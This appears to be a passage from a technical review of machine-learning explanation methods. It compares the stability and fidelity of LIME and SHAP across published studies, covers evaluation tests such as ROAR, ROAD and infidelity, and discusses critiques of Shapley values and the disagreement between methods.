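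Stadler and colleagues tested the method on a one-feature curve, with 10 samples per explanation and 100 runs at each of 11 inputs. Its average error was lower than LIME's at 10 of the inputs and about 35% higher at the other, which was on the edge of the data. The method assumes that the user already has a good kernel width, and the experiment took its widths from OptiLIME, which runs LIME many times to find one. The method can therefore save model calls only if finding a suitable width takes few of them. The test also used only one feature, so it doesn't show how well the method works with 20.

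### Recent comparisons of LIME and SHAP

Văduva and colleagues calculated CIES for four kinds of tree ensemble on three datasets: telecoms customers who might leave, German Credit applicants, and employees who might resign. For each combination, they explained 100 test rows and 20 copies of each row with 3% noise in the numerical columns. When the training data wasn't rebalanced, SHAP scored higher than LIME in all 12 combinations, with exact SHAP values scoring between 0.81 and 0.97 and LIME between 0.52 and 0.83.

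TreeSHAP has an advantage in this test because it uses no random sampling. The published algorithm doesn't rerun LIME on the unchanged row, so the LIME scores may reflect both random variation and sensitivity to the input. The test also adds no noise to categorical columns, which make up 13 of the 20 columns in German Credit.

The index also depended on the model and training data. SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rarer class to the training data, left the random forest's index almost unchanged on the telecoms data. On the employee data, it raised LightGBM's accuracy from 86.4% to 87.4% but cut its SHAP-based index from 0.94 to 0.70. Some individual explanations scored zero, so a model's good average is weak evidence that one employee's explanation is repeatable.

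Văduva and colleagues also found that Lipschitz scores separated the models much more than CIES did. On a scale where 1 is perfectly stable, the random forest had a Lipschitz score of 0.84 and XGBoost 0.16, while their average CIES values were 0.93 and 0.85. The researchers explain the wider gap by volatile attributions for unimportant features. TreeSHAP's default output scale also differs between these two kinds of model, which may have contributed.

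In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found SHAP less stable than LIME. They explained neural networks on five datasets and also tested DeepLIFT, which traces a change in a network's output back to its inputs. By default, they made altered copies of each input by moving each numerical value about 5% of the way towards the centre of a nearby cluster and giving each categorical value a 5% chance of switching. They kept only copies with the same predicted class as the original. The table shows the average rank correlation between the original explanation and those of the copies, where 1 means an identical order.

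| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Rank correlation counts a swap between two unimportant features as much as one between the top two, whereas CIES gives the top features more weight. The SHAP figures are so low that sampling noise or an unsuitable setting seems likely to have contributed, and the comparison doesn't include the settings for SHAP or LIME. Vascotto and colleagues had also chosen DeepLIFT because it behaved more consistently in preliminary tests. DeepLIFT leads by a wide margin, but it can't explain the tree ensembles in the study by Văduva and colleagues.

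Patel measured the effect of rerunning an explanation separately from the effect of changing the data. He or she trained one random forest on the Adult census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then explained its predictions for 120 people. Kernel SHAP used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, and LIME used 5,000 samples with its own binning switched off. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges, and left the model unchanged. The table gives medians for reruns and for the version with 3 ranges of equal width. "Age's share" is age's attribution divided by the total size of all attributions.

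| Measure | Kernel SHAP | LIME | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in age's share between reruns | 0.0009 | 0.0044 | SHAP |
| Rank correlation between reruns | 0.997 | 0.944 | SHAP |
| Change in age's share after grouping ages | 0.052 | 0.012 | LIME |
| Rank correlation after grouping ages | 0.979 | 0.986 | LIME |

With all six ways of grouping ages, SHAP's age attribution changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as it typically did between reruns. LIME's age attribution changed by more than its rerun variation in only two of the six. Without the reruns, someone could have mistaken the other four changes for meaningful effects, but a user comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't have told them from noise. Because the grouped and ungrouped explanations shared a seed, these results show that the effect on LIME was small compared with its noise, but do not rule out an effect.

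SHAP's larger response isn't necessarily a weakness, because grouping ages into three ranges changed them by an average of 6.4 years, so the model received different inputs. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, grouping the ages is exactly equivalent to explaining the same model with grouped ages in both the input and the background. SHAP values must also add up to the change in the prediction, while LIME's starting value can absorb a change. LIME may have smoothed over the steps that the grouping created. Its median R², the usual measure of fit, stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, so it did not reveal that the explanations had changed.

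The grouping changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people and hardly affected the model's accuracy. Depending on the grouping, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class but had a change in SHAP's age attribution larger than 95% of the changes between reruns. The top three features typically stayed the same, so a lender that reported only those would have noticed little in this experiment. But if it had told applicants how much their age counted, it would have given many of them a noticeably different figure.

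## Measuring fidelity to the model

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Nobody knows the right explanation of a real black-box model in advance, so most fidelity tests alter the input, run the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Other tests use a model simple enough that the right explanation is known.

### Surrogate fit

The usual fidelity measure for LIME is the surrogate's weighted R². Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, write it as

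R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the black-box model's average output on the perturbed samples. Because the formula uses LIME's own samples and weights, a narrow kernel can raise R², as it did for patient A. If LIME used few samples, it is safer to calculate R² on a fresh set, because a surrogate can overfit the ones it was fitted to.

There is no natural threshold for acceptable fidelity. Judging by the earlier results from Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, an R² of 0.5 would be good for a linear surrogate on the Digits dataset but poor on Diabetes.

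To measure SHAP's fidelity, Nanduri and colleagues compare the model's output with the sum of the starting value and all the attributions. In detecting power line faults, they found a fidelity of 1.000 for a neural network and 0.985 for a random forest, and concluded that the explanations were faithful. But Kernel SHAP forces this sum to equal the model's output, so even an explanation that attributed the whole difference between the output and the starting value to one random feature would score 1.000.

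### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) introduced two tests of how well an explanation ranks the features. The deletion test replaces features one at a time, from largest attribution to smallest, and plots the model's output against the fraction replaced. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better because removing important features should make the output fall quickly. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

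*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27, and takes this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model completely stops recognizing the albatross. That is exact only if the predicted probability of an albatross stays at 1 and then drops to 0 all at once. A probability that fell in a straight line and reached 0 after 54% of the pixels were removed would give the same area, so the curve is worth checking as well as the score.

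Both tests depend on the replacement value, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Patient B has a fever, no cough and a score of 5. With a healthy person as the baseline, SHAP gives +5 to the fever and 0 to the absence of a cough, so the fever is replaced first. With the feverish ward as the background, SHAP gives 0 to the fever and +1.5 to the absence of a cough, so the absence of a cough is replaced first. The table shows B's score before any replacement and after one and two replacements.

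| Replacement values | Fever first | Absence of a cough first | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy person | 5, 0, 0 (area 1.25) | 5, 5, 0 (area 3.75) | fever first |
| A ward patient with a fever and a cough | 5, 5, 2 (area 4.25) | 5, 2, 2 (area 2.75) | absence of a cough first |

Replacing "no cough" with the healthy person's value changes nothing, because a healthy person has no cough either. Likewise, replacing the fever with the ward patient's value changes nothing. Each explanation therefore scores better on the test that uses a comparison like its own.

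The results also depend on the number of features replaced per step, the output scale and how the features are sorted. Sorting by absolute value may put a feature with a large negative attribution first, and replacing it would probably raise the output. Neither test checks the sizes of the attributions, so attributions of 5 and 0.1 score the same as 5 and 4.9.

### Correlation, infidelity and monotonicity

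Other measures do use the sizes. One draws many subsets S of the features, replaces each subset, and calculates the correlation between

Σ φᵢ over the features in S  and  f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) credit this measure to Ancona and colleagues. Names for such measures vary, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists "faithfulness correlation" and "faithfulness estimation" as separate metrics. The first normally uses subsets of features, while the second replaces single features, so a "faithfulness" score should be reported with its definition.

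Yeh and colleagues propose infidelity, which replaces the correlation with an average squared error:

infidelity = average of [ I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here I is a random change to the input, and I·φ is the change in output that the attributions predict. A lower score is better. If the features are coded 1 for present and 0 for absent, I·φ is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. The user chooses how to draw I, which could remove a random subset of features, move every feature to a noisy baseline or, in an image, remove a square patch. Yeh and colleagues suggest patches because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

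The two measures can differ considerably. For Patient A, who has a fever, a cough and a score of 2, SHAP with a healthy baseline gives each symptom +1, while LIME with a very narrow kernel and no ridge penalty gives each about −3.

| Removed | Actual fall in the score | SHAP's prediction | Narrow LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| cough | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| both | +2 | +2 | −6 |

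The correlation over these three rows is exactly +1 for SHAP and −1 for LIME, although LIME predicts both single removals correctly and SHAP has the wrong sign for both. Correlation only checks whether the predicted and actual changes rise and fall together. With the three rows weighted equally, infidelity is 10.7 for SHAP and 21.3 for LIME. With single removals only, it is 16 for SHAP and 0 for LIME. No pair of attributions can bring infidelity over all three rows below 7.1, because a sum cannot capture how the symptoms interact. Attributions of −0.33 for each symptom reach this minimum.

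Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output, so a score for probabilities isn't comparable with one for log-odds. Scores are also comparable only if the attributions have the same form. Without binning, LIME's coefficients are slopes per unit of a feature, whereas each SHAP value is a feature's whole contribution to the output. Yeh and colleagues advise making separate comparisons for each kind of attribution.

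Monotonicity is another check on the order of the features, and its definition also varies. A common version starts with every feature replaced, restores them from least to most important, and counts how often each restoration changes the output by at least as much as the one before. For patient B with a healthy baseline, restoring the absence of a cough changes nothing and restoring the fever then raises the output by 5, so the order passes. For patient A, whichever symptom is restored first raises the output by 5, and the other then lowers it by 3, so every ranking fails. A poor monotonicity score may therefore be due to an interaction in the model rather than a bad explanation.

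### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation has no attributions to rank, so researchers usually test the change that it proposes. The common measures are:

- **Validity:** the share of inputs for which the proposed change meets the class condition. Failed searches should stay in the denominator.
- **Size:** the number of features changed, or the total change with each feature divided by its spread.
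- **Plausibility:** how closely the changed input resembles real data, measured for example by an autoencoder's reconstruction error or the distance to the nearest training row.

For the contrastive explanations method, validity mostly measures how often the search fails. As with the handwritten digits, size and plausibility often conflict.

None of these measures checks whether every listed change was needed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) includes this requirement by defining a contrastive explanation as a set of features that can change the prediction and from which no feature can be dropped. A quick check is to undo each change separately. For the rejected loan applicant described earlier, "no missed payment and a loan of 18,000" passes because undoing either change brings back the rejection, but "no missed payment and a loan of 8,000" fails because the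 smaller loan is enough by itself.

A pertinent positive needs a stricter test than the software applies, because the predicted class may change when the dropped features move away from their no-information values. For example, Patient B's fever has a sufficiency of only ½ over the four symptom patterns.

### Tests that favour one method

Yeh and colleagues proved that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the test changes the input. If the test removes one feature at a time, the best attributions are the effects of those removals, a method known as occlusion. If it makes tiny changes to single features, the best attributions are the model's gradients. If it samples subsets of features using Shapley kernel weights, the best attributions are Shapley values. If it always moves the whole input to one fixed baseline, any attributions that sum to the difference between the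 model's outputs at the input and at the baseline get a perfect score.

Testing a new method with that method's own way of removing features shows little. The earlier LendingClub experiment by Chen and colleagues, which set features to their averages, had this problem.

It helps to run the test with at least two replacement rules, ideally including one that none of the methods uses. If the ranking changes between rules, evaluators should report this and name the rule that suits the reader's question.

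A fidelity test also needs a random ranking as a control. With 20 features, there are only 1,140 possible sets of three, so someone explaining a single loan decision can remove each set in turn and see where the explanation's top three rank. If 400 other sets change the prediction more when removed, the explanation has probably missed an influential feature.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If the output falls, the removed features may have mattered, or the model may just be unreliable on such inputs.

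Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how badly a network can perform on images unlike those it was trained on. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from their being unlike its training images.

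Their remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Explain the model's prediction for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest attributions, such as the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better explanation method.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When the model was not retrained, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. When it was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the features were removed.

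In tests on three sets of photographs, the basic gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. The tests did not include LIME or SHAP.

ROAR's retrained networks are different models from the one that produced the explanations, so the test partly measures which features carry information in the data, a point *GANMEX* (2020) also makes. If two columns are copies of each other, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, because it needs an explanation for every training example. With 10,000 rows, 20 features and 100 background rows, Kernel SHAP's default settings would take about 2.1 billion model calls before any retraining.

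The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct class. Suppose a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the test removes pixels on that side. The retrained network can then infer the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes this leak and proposes ROAD (RemOve And Debias) to reduce it. ROAD fills each removed pixel with a noisy mixture of its neighbours, which makes the hole hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Rong and colleagues found that, with ROAD, the ranking of explanation methods depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first.

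ROAD, like ROAR, can give a better result for an attribution map that has gained no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps, which can't add such information, before running both tests. One kind of blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, probably because the tests then remove solid areas instead of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same total area was removed, though neither choice used any knowledge of the model.

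These results come from images, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. For tables, the comparable risk is an impossible row, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Taking all the replacement values from a single real row avoids some impossible rows, but not those created by mixing two people's data.

Someone can also deliberately build a model whose LIME or SHAP explanations mislead, so a good fidelity score is no guarantee of honesty.

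### Models with a known answer

If a model is simple enough to read, researchers can check explanations of its predictions against the real reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with book and DVD reviews. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, then asked each explanation method for ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models used, on both kinds of model and both datasets. A simpler method, which removed the most influential word one at a time, did much worse on the trees because removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

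This was good evidence that LIME could find the right features in a sparse model. But the test used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the current default for tabular data, and Ribeiro and colleagues tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation. Recall also ignores the signs and sizes of the weights, so a list of the right ten words would have perfect recall even if every weight had the wrong sign.

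"Why Should I Trust You?" also reports a second test, on models that were harder to interpret. For each review, the test marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them changed the model's prediction. It then checked whether LIME's surrogate gave the same result. LIME matched the model more often than the other methods did, for all four kinds of model.

Synthetic benchmarks extend this idea by generating the data from a known formula. OpenXAI, an open-source collection of datasets, models and metrics, includes synthetic data and can compare explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression model. The choice of right answer can favour one method here too. Suppose a model returns 2x₁ + x₂, both features average 0, and the input is x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1. The coefficients rank x₁ first, but the SHAP values are 0.2 and 1, which rank x₂ first.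 SHAP would fail a test based on coefficients even though its values are correct by its own definition.

A trained model may also differ from the formula that generated its data. If the model learned the wrong rule, an explanation that matches the formula is unfaithful to the model.

### Can SHAP rank irrelevant features first?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that Shapley values are fundamentally unsuited to explaining predictions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* evaluates them against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

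Their main example has four features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The input is all zeros, so the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 1, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Changing any one of the other three to 1 would change the output, so they are all relevant.

When all 16 inputs are equally common, feature 1 has a SHAP value of +0.172 and the other features have −0.120 each. Feature 1 has the largest value even though it is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Huang calculated the values exactly, so there is no sampling error. Because the features are independent, the conditional and interventional values are equal.

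They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.90%, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. The rates are lower when counted by input, because each function has 16 inputs and the figures above include it if the problem occurs for any of them. Of about 1.05 million combinations of function and input, roughly 10% had an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and 0.16% had an irrelevant feature in first place. These results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because real models are not random functions.

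*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives the first version of the argument. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models with continuous outputs.

One could reply that the values' signs should be considered too. Feature 1's positive value means it pushed the output towards 1, against the prediction, so a list of supporting features would include only the three relevant ones. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that feature 1 plays no role in setting or changing this prediction. They also found cases in which the two misranked features had the same sign, though these made up only about 1% of the combinations.

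A more basic objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the objection and responds that features of "paramount importance" for a prediction can have a Shapley value of 0. It also quotes Strumbelj and Kononenko's earlier claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

The quoted claim is less precise than the Shapley axiom, which covers only features that add nothing to any coalition. Feature 1 is not such a feature, because switching it from 0 to 1 would change the output if feature 2 were 1 and the others 0. The example therefore contradicts the quoted claim but not the axiom. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) treats axioms of this kind as descriptions of how a method behaves, not as requirements for every useful method.

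A value of 0 for a feature in one explanation doesn't show that the model ignores that feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that a feature's contribution can vary across inputs and happen to be 0 at one of them.

The objection seems right about what SHAP measures, but the critics are right about how people are likely to read it. An applicant who sees a large SHAP value may assume that the decision depended on that feature. Establishing whether it did requires a separate check that changes the feature alone and together with others.

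Relevance also has drawbacks. It is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how much a feature mattered. It requires a guarantee over every combination of feature values, including ones that can't occur in practice, and Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the calculation can be very demanding for complex models.

The critics no longer reject Shapley values altogether. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but proposes a new definition of SHAP scores, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other Shapley-based measures that could avoid the problem. A simple way to avoid it is to give a coalition the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, feature 1 then gets 0 and the other three get ⅓ each.

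### How LIME and SHAP compare

In recent tests, no method is consistently the most faithful. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) explains a neural network on three synthetic datasets, with ten random seeds for each. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses two real datasets and averages over a "Rashomon set", a group of different models that predict about equally well. The two papers define faithfulness differently, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

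| Dataset | Random attributions | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, non-linear | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic, piecewise | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| California Housing | about 0 | 0.711 | 0.626 |
| Wine Quality | about 0 | 0.313 | 0.290 |

The random column is a baseline for the other scores. A faithfulness of 0.66, for example, is only 0.10 above the 0.56 that random attributions scored on the same data. In the first three rows, the confidence intervals for LIME and SHAP overlap. In the last two rows, scores differ much more between datasets than between methods.

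*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. It groups the results by model performance and finds no clear winner in the low and middle ranges. LIME's faithfulness varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Faithfulness also tended to be lower where the models agreed on a wrong answer, especially for LIME, which is a problem for anyone who uses explanations to investigate mistakes.

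An audit study from August 2026 shows how easily a fidelity score can mislead. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, used 253 records on food security in Madagascar, with 83 features and four levels of malnutrition. They explained 30 test cases for each of three models. For each case, they replaced the top 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features with their means and calculated

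fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top features replaced)| / |f(x)|

For XGBoost, the score stayed near 0.62 at every level with both SHAP and LIME. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since a model that always predicts close to 0 or 1 may change its prediction by a similar amount whichever features are removed. They conclude that fidelity scores stop being useful when a model is overfitted.

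However, by this formula, a score near 1 means that the prediction hardly changed, whereas the paper interprets it as a sign that the top features mattered. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the average relative change in the prediction:

| Model | Top 3 replaced, SHAP | Top 3 replaced, LIME | Top 82 replaced, SHAP | Top 82 replaced, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 14.2% | 12.5% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
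| XGBoost | 38.0% | 37.8% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Neural network | 16.1% | 1.6% | 26.5% | 26.6% |

For the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by 1.6%, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's. Ralinirina and colleagues describe LIME's top three as important, but under the formula, such a small change indicates the opposite. This error also affects their overall Trust Score, which averages fidelity with a stability score and puts LIME ahead for this network by 0.812 to 0.729. Reversing the fidelity scores puts SHAP ahead by 0.47 to 0.43.

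The flat result for XGBoost could mean that both methods found the few features this model relied on, since replacing three features changed the prediction as much as replacing 82. It could also mean, as Ralinirina and colleagues think, that almost any replacement has the same effect. Replacing three features at random would distinguish these two possibilities, but the published results don't include such a control.

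All four comparisons cover only attribution methods, and Ralinirina and colleagues note that their procedure would need adapting for counterfactuals. The earlier comparisons of MACEM and CEM-MAF with LIME included a contrastive method, but they tested class conditions and people's ratings and left out SHAP. *GANMEX* comes closer to a shared fidelity test for contrastive questions. It explains why a network chose one class rather than another, removes the pixels the explanation marks, and retrains a classifier for each pair of classes. Its explanations did better than those with an all-zero baseline, although ROAR's problems also apply to this version.

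## What to do when the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one with a past bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and the other with it as a reason against.

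All but one thought that the raw values from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose LIME and SHAP rank four features of a loan application by size, with these signs:

- LIME: missed payment (−), loan size (−), income (+), savings (+)
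- SHAP: missed payment (−), income (−), savings (+), loan size (−)

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that both lists contain (k = 3 here) | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share of the top k with the same sign and position | 1/3 |
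| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings of chosen features, here all four | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

The feature agreement of 2/3 is the lowest possible here, because any two top-three lists drawn from four features share at least two. Two random top-k lists drawn from n features share k/n of their features on average. One of the study's datasets, COMPAS, had seven features, and the researchers compared the top five, so random lists would have a feature agreement of about 0.71 on average.

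The study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP used the same image patches and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95, a sign agreement of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreements.

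They then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on if the two conflicted. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input, a simple gradient method, in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition seems particularly risky, because an accurate explanation of a faulty model can look wrong.

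Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% for practitioners without a principled approach therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. Fidelity scores may not resolve the conflicts either, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are so many metrics that users are unsure which to choose.

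There are few recent figures on agreement between LIME and SHAP. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that the two agreed on the top three features in 91.4% of 500 cases in which a security model had flagged activity as high-risk. But the paper describes SHAP's tree explainer as incompatible with that model, so the SHAP values must have come from another explainer or another model, which makes the figure hard to interpret. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME on German Credit. The three showed similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking account status, but sometimes differed in the direction or size of the importance they gave to the same range of a feature's values.

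### Why two correct explanations can differ

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight explanation methods all do a version of the same thing. Each looks for the simple model g that minimises

average over ξ of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

where f is the black-box model, x₀ is the input, ξ is a random change to the input, and ℓ is the loss, which measures the mismatch between f and g. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood in which g imitates f. All eight methods use a linear g, and they differ in the neighbourhood and the loss. Five of them are:

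| Method | Random change to the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switch units off, in patterns weighted by LIME's kernel | squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | switch units off, in patterns weighted by the Shapley kernel | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | add Gaussian noise | difference in slopes |
| Gradient | add vanishingly small Gaussian noise | difference in slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | multiply the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | difference in slopes |

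In this framework, LIME and Kernel SHAP differ only in how they weight the patterns. LIME's software for tabular data also differs in its binning and sampling. Han and colleagues don't consider a surrogate with yes-or-no units a true approximation of a model with continuous inputs.

Their "no free lunch" theorem states that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood unless the surrogate family can reproduce the model. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the family can achieve over all inputs. Every surrogate is then wrong by at least d on some input. So however accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its largest error is at least d in any other neighbourhood that includes that input.

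For the fever and cough score, d is 2 points. Any formula that adds a starting value and one number per symptom is off by at least 2 points for at least one of the four symptom patterns. The next table shows where LIME and SHAP make their errors when they explain patient A, who has both symptoms.

| Patient | Model's score | LIME's surrogate, width 0.5 | SHAP's surrogate, healthy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
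| Fever and cough (A) | 2 | 2.11 | 2 |
| One symptom | 5 | 4.16 | 1 |
| No symptoms | 0 | 6.21 | 0 |

LIME is roughly right for A and for patients one symptom away, but badly wrong for a healthy person. SHAP is exact for A and the healthy person but wrong by 4 for everyone in between.

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by a rule called model recovery. If the black-box model is simple enough to belong to the surrogate family, the explanation should return that model. For a linear model with continuous features, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return the coefficients, while LIME and Kernel SHAP, with zero as the missing value, return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend noise-based methods for continuous data, and LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion for yes-or-no data. They found none of the eight methods they examined suitable for other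 discrete data.

The rule treats the slope as the right answer, which won't suit everyone. An applicant who wants to know how much income contributed to a score needs the coefficient multiplied by a difference in income, which SHAP provides. The paper's experiments support choosing a method by its purpose. On a network that predicted life expectancy, LIME and Kernel SHAP were among the best at identifying features that could be set to zero with little effect, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best when the test added small amounts of noise.

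### What a SHAP value can't reveal

People often use attributions to guess how a prediction would change if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP can be no better than random guessing for this. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it has local accuracy, meaning that its attributions add up correctly. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

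A model with one feature shows why this happens. The feature's SHAP value is the model's output for the input minus the average output over the background. Suppose the feature is income, an applicant who earns 30,000 scores 10, and the background average is 5. Income then gets +5, whether the score rises or falls with income around 30,000, as long as the average stays at 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. For any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling, a rich enough class of models contains a model of each kind with the same attribution for that feature. If a test uses only the attributions, its guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin flip. The theorem assumes continuous features, some background values outside the small range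 of interest, and a model class that includes piecewise linear functions, as most classes of neural networks do.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could reveal which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in nearly every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. But their version of LIME sampled very close to the input, so its successes are weak evidence about LIME's default tabular settings, which sample from the whole dataset.

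Sarpong and Commey cite this work as proof that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. The theorem is narrower and concerns only what a user can infer from certain attributions. Attributions can still be reliable for linear models, and gradients can be reliable for very small changes to the input. A user can also change the feature and run the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if ten features change together, about 20,000 model evaluations would detect such an effect with over 90% probability. By the same formula, five evaluations are enough for a single feature. The guarantee doesn't cover tree ensembles, because their outputs change in jumps.

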